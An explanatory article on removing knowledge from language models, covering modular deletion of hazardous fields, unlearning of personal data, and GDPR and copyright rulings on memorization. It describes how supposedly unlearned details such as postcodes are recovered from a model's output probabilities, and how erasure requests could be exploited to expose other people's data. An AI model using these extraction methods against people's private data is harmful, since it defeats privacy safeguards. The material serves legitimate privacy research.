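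For open-weight models, the developer would delete the modules before release. *GRAM momentum edition*, a newsletter from AE Studio, which developed GRAM with Anthropic, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pointed to the research as a promising way to make such models safer. Deleting the modules would protect the public version about as well as filtering, with the same weakness to fine-tuning on enough of the right text. Keeping the modules for trusted users would add a new risk, because a single leaked module would restore full knowledge of its field to every copy of the model that people had already downloaded.

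Removing a module also doesn't stop a user from pasting virology papers into the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to have this weakness, as filtering does. In an online discussion of Roland and colleagues' work, one commenter points out that the developer of a closed model can at least inspect what users paste in.

### Topics and abilities

The modules correspond to topics because a classifier can label text by topic. The security module, for example, learned from academic papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems. But finding a flaw in a program also requires understanding code, and the general weights were trained on 2.4 billion tokens of code. Without the security module, the model is worse at predicting security papers. Nobody tested whether it is also worse at finding flaws.

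The boundary can also be too broad, since a virology module takes in whatever virology papers contain, including harmless material. Cloud and colleagues hope routing could isolate a narrower set of abilities than filtering can, but they accept that removing an ability may unavoidably harm others that depend on it.

All of these experiments measured how well models predict text. Roland and colleagues looked at a few sentences token by token and found that removing a module mainly affected the prediction of specialist terms, such as "fission" in a sentence about nuclear physics. A model that had lost its knowledge of a field should show this pattern, but so might one that had only become worse at the field's vocabulary. Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small for WMDP scores to mean much.

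The largest model has 5 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, and it was not an assistant. A developer would have to fine-tune it to make it one, and nobody yet knows whether fine-tuning would keep the fields separate or mix them again. Roland and colleagues also warn that the method would add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

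## Erasing one person's data from a model

A developer can reserve part of a network for virology because it knows before training that it may want to remove it, but it can't know which private individuals will ask it to erase their details. These requests usually arrive after training, and the detail may appear in only one or two of several hundred million documents.

Article 17 of the European Union's GDPR, the right to erasure, entitles people to have an organization erase their personal data without undue delay in certain cases, such as when the organization no longer needs the data or used it unlawfully. There are exceptions, including one for freedom of expression. Deleting a page from a training dataset is simple once somebody has found it. If a model has already trained on the page, the developer also has to work out whether the model learned the person's details, remove them from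 the model and check that they are gone.

Erasing one person's data should in some ways be easier than removing hazardous knowledge. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* that a detail such as a phone number has one correct form, so a tester can measure exactly how much of it is left. Knowing one person's number also doesn't help anyone work out another's, whereas knowledge of how to carry out a cyberattack overlaps with knowledge of ordinary computer security.

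One person's data is hard to locate in a training set. A search for "Maria Lindqvist" finds other people with that name and misses a page that gives her number but calls her only "the choir secretary". Deletion requests also keep arriving, and repeated unlearning can damage a model. When Xu, Yue and colleagues applied a hundred requests in a row to Yi-6B, the model also stopped answering correctly about text it was meant to keep.

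### Forgotten details in a model's output probabilities

In a study published in August 2026, Hu and colleagues invented 400 people to avoid using real private data, pairing each of 20 first names with each of 20 last names. Each person had a year of birth, a blood type, a six-character postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number. Four differently worded questions about each detail made 6,400 question-answer pairs. The researchers fine-tuned two open-weight models, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B, until they could reproduce the answers word for word.

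They then had the models unlearn one kind of detail at a time. For birth years and blood types, the models had to unlearn the details of 20 people, and for postcodes and insurance numbers, those of 5 people. They tried five methods: gradient ascent, two versions of it that also use a retain set, negative preference optimization, and a form of preference optimization that trains the model to give replies such as "I don't know".

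A chatbot's user normally sees only its answer. Hu and colleagues also examined the probabilities the unlearned models gave to possible answers. One version of gradient ascent appeared to have removed the postcodes completely, and the model answered questions about them with nonsense. But the researchers recovered the postcodes from its probabilities with a score of nearly 97%. The score is based on individual characters and the test covered only five people, so it probably means that they got almost every character right.

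The results for preference optimization, on DeepSeek-7B, show how little a refusal proves. A score of 0 means that the tester got the detail exactly right, and 1 means that the answer was entirely wrong:

| Detail | Asking the model directly | Examining its probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Blood type | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Social insurance number | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Postcode | 0.47 | 0.13 |

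For birth years, a score of 0.03 corresponds to an average error of about seven months. Negative preference optimization resisted recovery better, but it had also removed less to begin with, scoring only 0.55 on birth years. A broader search of that model's probabilities still came closer to the true postcodes and insurance numbers than the same number of random guesses.

To check that their technique was not supplying the answers, the researchers also applied it to a model trained on everything except the details to be forgotten. That model scored close to guessing, so the leak came from what the unlearned models had kept. Deeb and Roger had found that gradient ascent with a retain term seemed to delete invented birthdays, since retraining did not bring them back. Hu and colleagues used a different method to recover invented birth years after similar unlearning, so a model that passes one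 test may still fail another.

The researchers had some advantages that an outsider might lack. They had the weights, knew which unlearning method had changed them, and knew the format of each detail. The models had also learned the details recently, from repetitive text. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see its probabilities, and Hu and colleagues describe their techniques as simple and far from optimal. They also found that the settings that best resisted recovery often substantially damaged the model's other abilities.

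### Checking that a detail is gone

Hu and colleagues could score their results only because they had the true answers. The Enron experiment also depended on a list of real addresses. A developer that erases Maria's phone number from all its records can no longer test whether the model gives it out. If the developer keeps a copy for testing, it has not fully erased the number.

An output filter has the same problem, because it needs some record of the number to recognize it. The developer could store a hash, a scrambled version that a program can compare with the model's output. But there are only ten billion ten-digit numbers, so anyone who obtained an ordinary hash could try them all. Maria could supply the number again for each test, but few people would want to keep sending a company the number they had asked it to forget.

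### How removing one person's data can expose another's

Removing data from a model, even completely, can make other people's data less private. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *The Privacy Onion Effect* with image classifiers trained on a standard collection of 50,000 labeled photographs. They measured exposure by membership inference, in which an attacker uses a model's outputs to guess whether a particular example was in its training data. They then removed the 5,000 most exposed photographs and trained new classifiers on the other 45,000.

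The researchers set the attack to wrongly flag only one in 10,000 photographs that were not in the training data. At that setting, it originally identified 1.5% of all the training photographs, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 less exposed ones. The researchers expected the rate for those 45,000 to stay at 0.1% after they removed the most exposed photographs, but it rose to 0.6% because the removal had exposed some photographs that used to be safe.

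Removing 5,000 random photographs did not have this effect, so the smaller dataset was not the cause. Carlini and colleagues found that a few similar examples can hide an unusual one. For ten of the newly exposed photographs, removing 25 carefully chosen others accounted for more than half of the increase in exposure. Suppose a dataset has two photographs of hairless cats. A classifier that has learned from one can partly recognize the other, but if the owner of the first withdraws it, the classifier has to memorize the second. An attacker could exploit this by asking a developer to erase the examples that hide someone else's.

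Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found a similar effect in language models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted email addresses from the Enron corpus, each appearing once. They gave the model 25,000 short prompts and noted every inserted address it produced. They then deleted those addresses from the data and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-2 XL. The new model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it produced others that the first model had not. The same prompts stopped producing addresses only after four rounds of deletion and retraining.

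Training involves chance, so a second model might produce some new addresses even without a deletion. To test for this, Borkar and colleagues also retrained five models on the full data. In all five comparisons, the models retrained after a deletion revealed more new addresses than those retrained on the full data. The first model had already given these addresses unusually high probabilities, so it was probably close to producing them.

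Some of the new addresses may be guesses. In a related experiment, most addresses that surfaced late in training did so after the model had trained on other text containing the same names, which would also help it guess an address like first.last@company. Borkar and colleagues did not test phone numbers, which would be harder to guess. Still, researchers judge other unlearning methods by comparing them with deleting the documents and retraining, which here protected some people but exposed others.

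### A guarantee made during training

Differential privacy limits how much a model can depend on any one person's record in the first place. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let $A$ be the training procedure. For every set $S$ of possible models, the procedure must satisfy

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The condition has the same form as the definition of unlearning, but it applies to training itself. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, training is nearly as likely to produce the same model without Maria's record, so erasing the record would change little. Developers usually meet the condition by limiting how much each example can contribute to an update and then adding random noise.

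A model that never trained on the address containing mq7482 has at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing its four digits. Under differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, training on a single record that contains the address can raise that chance to at most 2.7 in 10,000. The guarantee holds for every possible dataset, so it still holds if other people withdraw their data.

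The guarantee weakens quickly if a detail is in many records. If Maria's address is at the foot of 50 emails and each email counts as one record, the limit rises from $e^{1}$ to $e^{50}$, which is too high to protect anything. To prevent this, the developer would have to find everything about her and treat it as one record. The guarantee also doesn't stop a model from learning the firm's naming convention from her colleagues' addresses and working out an address that follows it.

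Carlini and colleagues note that strong privacy guarantees typically reduce a model's accuracy. Feldman's argument about rare examples helps explain the loss, since a method that keeps a model from storing a phone number it has seen only once also keeps it from storing useful facts that are just as rare. Because the protection comes from the training procedure, a developer can't add it to a finished model when a request to erase someone's data arrives.

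### Whether a model contains personal data

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that a model's weights contain no personal data. If that is right, the weights hold nothing to erase under Article 17 of the GDPR.

The first concerns how models represent text. A model breaks the name "Mia Müller" into fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and its weights record how fragments tend to follow one another. European courts have treated things like vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they point to a particular person or that person's property. According to the commissioner, neither the fragments nor the relationships between them point to a person or their property in this way.

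The second argument is that extracting personal details from a model takes too much effort to count as a means of identification. European case law considers only lawful means that do not require disproportionate time, cost or labor. Extraction takes expertise, may be illegal if it bypasses safeguards, and requires the training data to confirm that an output is real. The commissioner concludes that people can demand that their data be erased from a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not from the model.

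The first argument seems too broad, because it would also apply to a computer file of phone numbers, which contains personal data even though it consists of small units that mean nothing individually. The commissioner replies to a similar comparison, with encrypted text, that no key can restore a model's training data. That is true of the dataset as a whole, which is far too large to fit in the weights. But an erasure request is about one detail, and models reproduce some details exactly, as GPT-J did with hundreds of phone numbers.

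The argument about effort is stronger, at least when the detail appeared once and the model is closed and has good safeguards. It is weaker for open-weight models, because their users can turn the safeguards off. The need for training data is also less of an obstacle than it seems, because the person making the request already knows the correct answer.

Other experts disagree with the Hamburg position. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) argue in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* that if a model has memorized data about identifiable people, the GDPR continues to apply after training. Germany's federal data protection commissioner said in a press release opening a public consultation (BfDI, 2025) that language models can reproduce personal information verbatim from their training data.

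The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities, rejected any general answer. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) describes how personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters in mathematical form and still be extractable. A model trained on personal data is therefore not always anonymous, and the authorities have to decide case by case. To count as anonymous, a model must meet two conditions:

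1. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training data is insignificant.
2. The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether intentionally or not, is also insignificant.

Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to extract personal data from the model. This fits the experimental evidence better than a blanket rule, because how much a model memorizes varies greatly with its size, its training data and how often a detail recurs. But it also makes the decision depend on extraction tests, and earlier tests have repeatedly found less memorized data than later, more thorough ones.

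The two positions lead to different results when a developer trains a model unlawfully. On the Hamburg view, another company can still use the model lawfully. The EDPB expects that company to make an appropriate check of how the developer trained the model. It considers the original violation irrelevant to later use only if the finished model is anonymous.

The Hamburg commissioner published the paper in July 2024 to stimulate debate. The EDPB adopted its Opinion five months later, and national authorities are supposed to take "utmost account" of it. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, has not settled the matter. Its November press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), describes a dispute over press publishers' rights as the first generative AI case to come before the court.

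### Memorized lyrics and copyright

Under copyright law, a German court has ruled that a model can contain a copy of a text. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. In November 2025, the court held that lyrics memorized in a model are reproductions, and that showing them to a user is a further reproduction (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). An exception for text and data mining covered preparing the training data, but not the training itself. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the court was convinced that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and ordered OpenAI to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany.

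The court's reasoning supports the view that weights can hold a particular text, but it does not establish that they hold personal data. Copyright law gives the owners of creative works, such as song lyrics, control over copying. Data protection law applies to information about identifiable people, such as their phone numbers, and not usually to song lyrics. Whether it covers a model depends on how likely someone is to obtain personal data from that model. Popular lyrics also appear on many web pages, so a model is much more likely to have memorized them than a phone number from one choir notice.

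The ruling is also not final. *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that OpenAI's appeal was still pending at the end of July, when the same court ruled largely in GEMA's favor against the AI music company Suno. That decision was not final either. Wyczik's *Lost in (incidental) memorization* criticizes the OpenAI ruling for stretching the meaning of "reproduction" to cover incidental memorization.

In the press publishers' case, a Hungarian company is suing Google over its Gemini chatbot. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice, recommended in November 2026 that the court decline to answer the questions about training, partly because nothing showed that the company's articles were in Gemini's training data. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that Szpunar still thinks the mining exception covers most training if the developer had lawful access to the works. The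 Munich court interpreted the exception more narrowly. The Court of Justice often follows an Advocate General's advice but does not have to.

### Filters, unlearning and retraining

A developer that receives a request from Maria has three main ways to keep her phone number from users:

| Remedy | What it does | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Blocks the number in answers from the developer's own service | The weights as they were, and a record of the number in the filter |
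| Unlearning | Makes the model less likely to give the number | Often, traces that someone with the weights can recover |
| Retraining without her data | Removes the influence of the documents that the developer found | Documents it missed, anything the model can infer, and possibly greater exposure for other people |

On the Hamburg view, a filter may be enough, since Article 17 applies only to the chatbot's inputs and outputs. If the weights do contain the number, a filter does not remove it, though it could still help a developer show that users are unlikely to obtain the number through queries. But the EDPB's test also covers what the developer itself could extract, and the developer can access the weights without the filter.

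Unlearning changes the weights, so it comes closer to what Article 17 requires, but so far it is hard to rely on. A method that looks perfect when a tester asks direct questions can leave nearly every character of a postcode recoverable. The developer would need to try several ways of recovering the data from the unlearned model, and a better way may still appear later.

Retraining the model without the person's data comes closest to literal erasure, but it is the least practical option for a single request. The developer could collect requests and retrain once for all of them, but Article 17 of the GDPR calls for erasure without undue delay. Retraining may be unnecessary for a detail that appeared once in the training data, because models often don't store such details.

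The Munich court faced a similar problem with lyrics. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court acknowledged how hard it is to remove training data from a model, but still required OpenAI to prevent further infringements. The law firm suggests combining filters with licensing or with retraining for future versions. For personal data, a developer could immediately delete Maria's pages from its dataset, block her number with a filter, and train its next model without the pages. Until then, the old weights may still contain the number. If the developer has released those weights, it can't erase anything from the copies others have downloaded.
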